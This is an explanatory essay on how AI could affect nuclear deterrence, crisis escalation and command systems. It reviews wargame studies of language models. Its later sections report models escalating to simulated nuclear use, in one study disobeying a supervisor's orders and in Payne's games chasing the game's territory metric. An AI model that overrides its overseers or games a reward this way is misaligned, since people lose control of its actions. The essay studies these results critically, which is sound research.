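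The closest historical parallel to a war over AI is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and had only a small arsenal. The Americans signaled that they would be deeply concerned, and that autumn the Soviet Union and China began talks. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow intended to attack or only wanted to frighten Beijing.

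No state has attacked a nuclear-armed great power to stop its nuclear programme. Fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason. Even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities, and an attacker could not be sure of finding them all. Also, by the time a country has a bomb, much of the shift in power that an attack was meant to prevent has already happened. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no bomb, but it had a large army close to Western Europe, and the Americans did not know where all its nuclear sites were.

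The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so a war between them over AI would be more dangerous than any of the attacks in the table. The historical record suggests that such a war is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about what leaders would do if they believed AI would soon take away their ability to retaliate, because they might then see waiting as the greater risk. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled deep into Russia to strike airfields where Russia kept nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion, so its decision is a poor guide to what China or the United States would do in peacetime.

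### Making an early attack less attractive

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says a state can try to avert an attack on its AI projects in three broad ways. It can protect the projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the rival. Threats work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, so Mueller recommends better methods of tracing covert attacks. Unlike new missiles, these methods do not make anyone else less safe.

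Other measures could make war more likely. Mueller's first heading includes striking the rival's forces before they can attack, which would give the rival good reason to expect war.

He also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That is difficult in the United States, because companies raise money by making large claims and have more influence on public expectations than the government does. According to Import AI, officials can't prepare for powerful AI unless they understand how powerful it might become, but that understanding may also make them more willing to attack.

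None of this removes the commitment problem, since a rising state could still break its promises later. Rendall and colleagues say AGI might help states make binding commitments, though nobody has shown that it can. Mueller more practically suggests offering benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. If the United States gave China access to new medical AI each year, for example, China would lose that access by attacking. But the arrangement would reassure China only if China could also penalize the United States for ending the supply once the United States no longer needed China's restraint.

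## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

If AI took away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, Fearon's reassurance would no longer hold, and a lead in AI might bring a decisive strategic advantage after all.

By the late 1980s, Americans were trying to use AI for "counterforce", meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes a research project to build software, using the AI of the time, that would turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to target Soviet mobile missiles.

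The present debate owes much to Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). States had protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that technology was weakening both methods. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, singles out more accurate weapons and better remote sensing. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance helps about as much against a silo as making the bomb eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

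Silos have been vulnerable for decades, so the debate about AI and deterrence is now mainly about mobile launchers and submarines. In 2017, Geist and Lohn asked nuclear and AI specialists whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. One group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the enemy would always be able to fool the AI.

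### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. To find mobile missiles, an attacker would combine photographs, intercepted signals and radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. AI could search this material far faster than people can.

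Imaging satellites can photograph a given place only intermittently. Most circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, as 38 North's *Resolution Matters* (2023) explains, but the planet turns beneath them, so each orbit covers a different strip. An attacker can shorten the gap between passes by using more satellites.

Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. After T hours it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 40T kilometres. Suppose also that one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The last column does not account for overlap between explosions.

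| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance travelled | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 6,400 |
| 90 minutes | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 400 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 44 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 or 2 |

Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter. But the launcher keeps moving until the warhead arrives, and a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. AI could cut image analysis from hours to minutes, though it would not shorten the flight. To do better than the 30-minute row, the attacker would have to fire from nearby, or track the launcher continuously and steer the weapon in flight.

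The example overstates the defender's chances in one respect, because heavy trucks mostly keep to roads. But it also leaves out decoys. With nine convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need ten times as many warheads. Crews can also move when no satellite is overhead. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* raises the possibility that North Korea did this in 2015 and 2016, when commercial images showed very little of its preparations for submarine missile tests.

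Gaps in satellite coverage are closing. By 2025 the American agency that runs spy satellites had launched more than 200 satellites in two years, partly to see the same places more often. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects AI to matter most in engineering. The satellites needed to watch missile launchers constantly rely on known technology but cost too much, and AI-assisted research could make them affordable.

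### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that only low-frequency sound travels far, that the ocean distorts it, and that growing ship traffic is adding background noise. Submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as British and French submarines did in the Atlantic in 2009.

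AI might detect a submarine by combining signals too faint to be useful separately. Besides sonar readings, these could include the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field and a surface wake that satellite radar might pick up. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors.

The number of sensors needed depends heavily on how far each can detect a submarine. To watch 30 million square kilometres, about a twelfth of the world's ocean, a navy would need roughly 95,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres. If AI doubled their range by separating fainter sounds from the noise, it would need about 24,000. The navy would still have to power them, collect their data and protect them in waters where the enemy could destroy them. The enemy could also jam them or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly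 close to home, where they are easier to protect.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But an attacker needs to find all of a country's submarines at the same time. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would make the attack fail.

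Former American officials disagree about how long missile submarines can stay hidden. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, said he did not think oceans transparent enough to expose submarines were close. Chris McGuire, who has worked on nuclear weapons and AI in government, was "profoundly worried" and would not bet on submarines staying hidden for even the next 5 to 10 years. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Neither official offered public evidence that any navy can already track modern American missile submarines continuously, so they disagree about how fast sensors will improve compared with countermeasures.

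A 2024 report from the Livermore laboratory suggested preparing for the worse case by supplementing submarines with road-mobile missiles (cited in Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). The United States has none, because politicians have assumed that Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their highways.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

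A country that could shoot down every incoming missile would not need to find its enemy's missiles on the ground. AI could help missile defences track many objects at once and choose which to attack, and could help engineers design cheaper interceptors. The defences would still have to tell warheads from decoys. This is hard in space, where there is no air to slow a light decoy balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path.

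Even a very good missile defence would let too many warheads through in a large attack. If it stopped 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads, 50 would reach their targets. But if a first strike had already destroyed all but 20, only one would be likely to arrive. Pimpale therefore treats missile defence as something that could make an imperfect first strike tolerable, which makes the two together more threatening than either alone.

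Current missile defences are nowhere near good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. By the end of 2023, America's defence against intercontinental missiles had hit its target in only a little over half of its tests. President Trump's planned Golden Dome would add interceptors in space, but an opponent could respond with more decoys, missiles that change course, or weapons that are not missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a large warhead across an ocean, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

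### Attacking command networks

The last method would stop anyone from launching the weapons without destroying them. AI could look for flaws in NC3 software, steal passwords or forge messages. It has become good at breaking into ordinary networks, but there is no public evidence that it can break into a nuclear command system.

Governments can keep their most important computers off outside networks, a precaution called an air gap. This helps but does not guarantee safety. The Stuxnet worm, for example, probably got into Iran's isolated enrichment plant on portable drives. Governments also cannot cut every link, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests protecting those links with strong encryption and randomised codes printed on paper.

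He also points out that disabled communications would probably recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government soon afterwards. Some states also plan for losing communications. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

An AI's attack on enemy satellites could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin imagines a conventional war in which an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide enemy weapons. If the same satellites serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

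### Would superintelligence overcome the countermeasures?

Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do than to imagine what it could. It could not break the laws of physics, know which route a commander would take if he chose by tossing a coin in private, or reliably predict the result of thousands of interacting events. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy.

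Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 separate targets. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it will destroy all of them about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it will succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one unnoticed flaw in the attacker's software could spoil the entire strike. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the odds well enough to rely on them.

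Besides using decoys, the defender can move weapons to unexpected places. Fearon mentions a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not follow. He also cites later work in which Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect strike may be beyond any computer.

He admits that he does not know what anyone could do about an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents. He also admits that some countermeasures are themselves dangerous, such as hiding nuclear devices in an enemy's country or programming missiles so that they need no further contact after launch.

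A bigger difficulty for his argument is that quieter submarines take many years to build, and a rival might not have that long. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, accepts that very fast progress could change the assessment. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large enough lead in AI capabilities could do so.

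But the attacker would also need time to build satellites, sensors and interceptors, and rivals would see many of them being deployed. The defender could send more submarines to sea and scatter its launchers within days. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger unless AI speeds up construction as well as invention, or finds a method that needs little new hardware.

### When fear is enough

A state would need to be almost sure of success before launching a first strike, but its rival might take dangerous precautions if it merely doubted that its own weapons would survive one. Suppose both governments think a first strike has a 60 per cent chance of destroying every weapon. The attacker would face a 40 per cent risk of losing its cities, and would probably hold back. The rival would see a 60 per cent chance of losing its deterrent, and might put its forces on alert, let junior commanders launch,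 or prepare to fire at the first warning. The other state could mistake any of these steps for preparations to attack.

Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a system for tracking launchers can be destabilising if others merely believe it works, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. Countries other than the intended target may also react. When the United States looks for ways to track a small nuclear power's launchers, Russia and China worry that it could use the same technology against them.

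Geist and Lohn saw signs of this in Russia's choice of weapons. Russia had once expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to give up its large silo-based missiles with several warheads. As it grew more anxious about American tracking of the mobile missiles, it invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. An enemy could destroy the Sarmat in its silo, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch it before an incoming attack landed. Russia had many other reasons to modernise, and Geist and Lohn infer this motive partly from debates in the military press.

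Chinese scholars have described a similar danger. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised by Saalman, argued that AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation to put leaders under pressure to strike first. It added that the problem was "not completely unsolvable", since states could strengthen their silos, deceive the other side's AI or attack its sensors.

States may also respond by building more weapons. Keir Lieber told Inside Science that nuclear strategists have a saying, "Killing people is good, killing weapons is bad." Threats to cities can produce a stable stalemate, but threats to weapons encourage the other side to build more and spread them out.

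### Where AI enters nuclear command

AI is also entering the systems that states use to control their own nuclear forces. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch. At the other extreme, staff who write reports about nuclear weapons presumably already use software that completes their words for them. The difficult cases lie in between:

- **Early warning.** AI could combine data from satellites and radars to judge whether an attack is under way.
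- **Planning.** It could choose flight paths for cruise missiles, or work out before a war which weapons should hit which targets.
- **Decision support.** It could estimate what an enemy has left and offer a leader options during a crisis.
- **Communications.** It could look for faults and intrusions in the networks that carry orders, and predict when parts will fail.

McGuire thinks AI has to be present throughout NC3 and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons should be off limits to it. But it can be unclear what counts as that decision. Vaddi describes a president approving a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and attack the individual targets, perhaps without any further human decision.

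### What nuclear states do and say

The United States publishes the most about AI and its nuclear forces. Only the president, advised by senior officers, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The agency that maintains American warheads has a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and inspect them. Congress has encouraged the Pentagon to use AI to combine sensor and intelligence data, provided that carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons still requires human action.

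China says less about its system. According to an American-commissioned study on which Saalman largely relies, orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing regional commands. China is also thought to be building a network of early-warning satellites and radars. A November 2025 government paper mentions early warning and rapid response and repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. AI could help sort the data from the satellites and radars, but official documents do not show whether it does.

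In India, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Official papers on military AI focus on borders, terrorism and conventional war, and a long list of applications published by the defence ministry in 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman found reports of AI being used to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles, which is very different from using it in nuclear command.

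Much of her evidence about weapons comes from media and industry reports. These sometimes count guidance or manoeuvring as AI, although missiles could do both before machine learning. Lin, in a more cautious summary, writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

Britain, France, the United States and China have all endorsed some form of human control over nuclear use. Russia has the best-known automated system.

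### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the political leadership. They seem to have chosen Perimetr instead, which kept people in the process and entered service in the mid-1980s.

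Outsiders know about Perimetr mainly from former Soviet officers and officials. In the usual account, it worked like this:

1. The leadership or the high command switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. If the system found these signs and lost contact with the high command, it passed launch authority to officers in a deep bunker.
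4. The officers decided whether to fire special command rockets.
5. The rockets flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimetr automated the check for an attack, the transfer of authority and the sending of orders, but left the decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

McGuire describes the Russian system as automated and says Moscow built it because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order. Geist and Lohn emphasise Moscow's fear of losing its leadership. If they are right about the officers in the bunker, distrust can't be the whole explanation, because those officers could still refuse to launch.

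Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimetr, argued that the system made a mistaken war less likely because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. This benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimetr. However, the system could deter them only if they knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. Russian media say Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

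### Would AI prevent false alarms?

Vaddi says that using AI in early warning could speed up detection and analysis, giving a president a few more minutes and better information. Geist and Lohn thought that a proven AI adviser might reduce human error. Chinese researchers have also suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable.

Fewer false alarms would be valuable, but nuclear attack is so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system could be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system always detects an attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Only one alarm in 11 would then be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, half of the alarms would still be false.

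If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one in a thousand a day, an alarm from the original system would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. How far to believe an alarm therefore depends on a political judgement of how likely an attack is, which sensors can't supply. Developers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train the system on, so they must use simulations.

A simulation caused a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. Officers checked with the warning sites, which had detected nothing. An AI might have identified the false alarm if it had been connected directly to those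 sites, but not if it had received only the computer's output.

People may also stop checking a computer's conclusions because they tend to trust them over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin describes a chain in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to making a confident recommendation, which the leader then approves. The leader is technically in the loop but has no independent information on which to disagree. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that an AI's menu of options may leave out creative ones. An enemy could also tamper with the training data or feed the system false signals.

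The danger of a mistaken alarm depends on the weapons as well as the software. A country that keeps its missiles in vulnerable silos may feel that it has to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive, so it has only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, while a country that relies on submarines can wait. Lin notes that getting rid of silo-based missiles would reduce the risk from false warnings, with or without AI, although he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. The case for waiting weakens if AI makes submarines easier to find.

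## Does AI advice make crises escalate?

AI can influence a nuclear launch decision even when a president makes it. In the days before, software may have steered the drones, sorted the intelligence and drafted the options. AI could make a crisis worse in three ways. Automated forces may act faster than people can stop them, officers may trust a machine that is wrong, and an AI adviser may recommend force even when its facts are right. Giving machines less freedom to fire would help with the first problem, and training officers better would help with the second. A government could give an aggressive AI adviser different instructions or replace it.

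### Machines that act before people can stop them

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed island with unmanned boats.

1. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel and heads towards a rival boat.
2. The rival's software classifies the swerve as an attack and jams the first boat's radio.
3. The first boat's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, and the boat fires.
4. Other boats on both sides join in.
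5. Two minutes later, each government learns that it is in a battle.

Every machine followed its instructions, and nobody chose to fight. Something similar happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has similar authority over two opposing navies.

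RAND tested this mechanism in a wargame described by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the governments in a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The machines' speed caused escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve.

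*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. A government might therefore deliberately give up its ability to intervene.

The RAND result comes from one game whose designers decided how the machines would behave, so it shows that fast machines could cause escalation but not how often they would. Leaders can also choose to stop after an unplanned clash. In October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. A president would find such restraint harder if machines had sunk a dozen ships before anyone could reach him.

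### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Suppose an aircraft approaches the fleet after the battle and the software labels it a bomber. The officer in charge has four minutes to decide whether to fire, and he has seen the software be right hundreds of times. A radio operator reports a civilian call sign, but the officer wrongly assumes that the software's label already reflects it, and he fires. The other government knows that the aircraft was an airliner, concludes that the attack was deliberate and prepares to retaliate.

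The officer's mistake is an example of automation bias. The software's good record makes such mistakes more likely, because people check less carefully when a system is almost always right.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn reported that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make officers overconfident in AI.

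*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This counts against the idea that soldiers will simply obey the computer, though it does not show that the cadets' training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The survey typically took 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers.

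Trusting a machine too little can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Advisers that favour force

An AI adviser could make a crisis worse even if it were accurate and its user had plenty of time. Suppose a prime minister asks how to respond to the loss of the airliner. The model recommends a missile strike on a naval base, on the grounds that a weaker response would invite more attacks. The other government asks its own model, which was trained on many of the same books on deterrence, and receives similar advice. After two rounds of strikes, both models recommend moving nuclear weapons forward.

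*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, tend to escalate crises. The researchers tested five models in a simulation of several countries, with one model playing all the countries in each game (Discover Magazine, *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*). All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

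The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 such models by Xu and colleagues. Some of the models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Neither study shows whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had two rounds, 21 possible actions and no nuclear options. The models agreed with the human teams on about half of the actions. On the rest, their aggressiveness depended on the model and the instructions. The teams' decisions were simulated either through a discussion among the players or by asking the model directly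 for the team's actions, and one method produced more actions, and more aggressive ones, than the other. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds. The study's results are more mixed than other researchers often suggest when they cite it as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts.

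### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other, and sometimes against copies of themselves. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

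Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Tactical use here means a limited strike on military targets, while a strategic attack threatens cities and the homeland. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached at least the level shown.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
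|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports sometimes confuse two figures of 95 per cent, one for nuclear threats and the other for tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for threats, which both sides made in that share of games. The figure for tactical use may be a little too high, because it seems to include any action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and the two levels just below all-out war are only threats. Three times, a model apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If each of those games ended without nuclear use, the correct figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent.

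All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. To imitate human error and technical failure, Payne gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, never milder. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, questions the accident mechanism. Since Payne chose the accident rate, the two accidental wars are little evidence of how often real ones would happen.

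The models never used any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal. The most conciliatory action they chose was to return to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all actions. In response to 268 nuclear threats and attacks, opponents reduced their level of force only a quarter of the time.

### Did the game reward escalation?

Under the game's rules, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was. A side won outright if its territorial lead became large enough. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a first limited strike made later threats more valuable. All-out nuclear war ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, and a country that launched one alone could win.

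The models had no access to the numerical value of each option, but they could track changes in territory. In one game, GPT-5.2's stated justification for several nuclear strikes was partly that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". A real leader would also care about citizens' survival, functioning cities and the years after the crisis.

The scenarios gave leaders reasons to escalate. In one, each leader was told that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". In another, defeat would mean imprisonment or execution for the country's leaders. In a third, backing down would cause allies to defect.

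The scenario may have strongly affected how far GPT-5.2 escalated. The model reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including the imminent nuclear attack and the threat to the regime, so Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

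League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closer to a direct test at the Livermore laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute and could write their own moves. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the freely written moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

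In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' escalation on their training text. Writers on nuclear strategy have said much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. The training text may teach models how to threaten, and a game that rewards threats may lead them to do so.

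### A test with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models without the competition for territory. The models chose responses to single questions about nuclear policy. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers changed the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to every model five times.

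In the escalation scenarios, models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never chose it.

This seems to contradict Payne's findings, partly because it concerns single answers and Payne's findings concern whole games. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, somebody would use a nuclear weapon in nearly half of the games. For that to happen in 95 per cent of games, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. So the number of decisions explains part of the gap, and the design of the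 games probably explains much of the rest. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference in model version can't explain the gap for that model.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. They used a setting that allows answers to vary, so a different setting might make the models more consistent. But consistency would not make them safe. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often, though it also chose no escalation most often.

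The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The difference between countries is not necessarily a bias, because governments have different policies. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

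The list of options also limited the results. When the researchers added "none of the above" in that follow-up, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. A study that offers only cooperation or refusal can therefore make a model that would cooperate conditionally look hostile.

### Would the models behave like this in a real crisis?

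A model may behave differently if it treats the crisis as fiction. In Payne's games, Gemini wrote of "performing for the cameras", which suggests that it was playing a character. But Claude doubted the warning of an imminent attack because the briefing listed only moderate confidence in the intelligence, much as a careful adviser might. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. None of this shows how a model would respond if a government truthfully told it that a war had started.

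No government is known to let a language model lead a country in a nuclear crisis, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. A more realistic use is to help planners write and compare options for a leader. The American armed forces already use AI to speed up targeting, but that is a different task. A government's own system would have special instructions and access to secret documents, so it might give different advice from the commercial model it is built on.

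A more basic limitation of the language-model experiments is that they all treated the model's choice as the outcome, with no leader deciding whether to follow it. They therefore measure what an AI adviser might recommend, not whether its advice would lead people to escalate a crisis. A leader might ignore a reckless recommendation, or find it useful for understanding how the enemy might think. A tired leader might accept it because a chart made it look precise.

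### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also correct misunderstandings that lead to war. Suppose satellites show a rival moving troops towards the border. Analysts fear an invasion, but a model compares the movement with ten years of exercises and shows that the rival has moved the same units every spring. It also detects that the field hospitals have stayed behind. The president waits a day, and the troops go home.

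AI could give leaders more time to think in a crisis by helping their staff prepare options faster. If leaders have 24 hours to respond and their staff need 18 to prepare the options, they have six hours to think. If AI cuts the preparation to two hours, they have 22. Kennedy spent nearly a week on his response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and several of his advisers moved away from an early preference for air strikes. But the extra time helps only if leaders use it and their rivals do not respond to faster staff work by setting shorter deadlines.

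Payne's games give some evidence that models can understand an opponent. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, on a scale from −95 to 1,000. But a 50-point margin is wide, since every conventional option from a diplomatic protest to total war lay between 3 and 100. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it reduced its own level of force. In another, it recognised the same kind of spiral but ordered several nuclear strikes anyway to avoid looking weak.

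A good forecast helps only if the adviser or the leader also wants to avoid war. Governments could ask a model to explain the crisis from the rival's point of view without asking it what to do. They could also ask it the same question several times and show leaders where the answers differ. Nobody has yet shown that either practice makes real leaders more cautious.

### What would settle the question

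League and Dawson propose an experiment to find what makes AI players escalate. They would use one crisis and one fixed version of one model, and vary whether the players receive a goal or choose their own and whether they select moves from a list or write them freely. That gives four versions of the game, and a few hundred runs might be enough. The game would be the main cause if nuclear use rose only when the researchers supplied a goal, while the model would be a more likely cause if nuclear use stayed high in all four versions.

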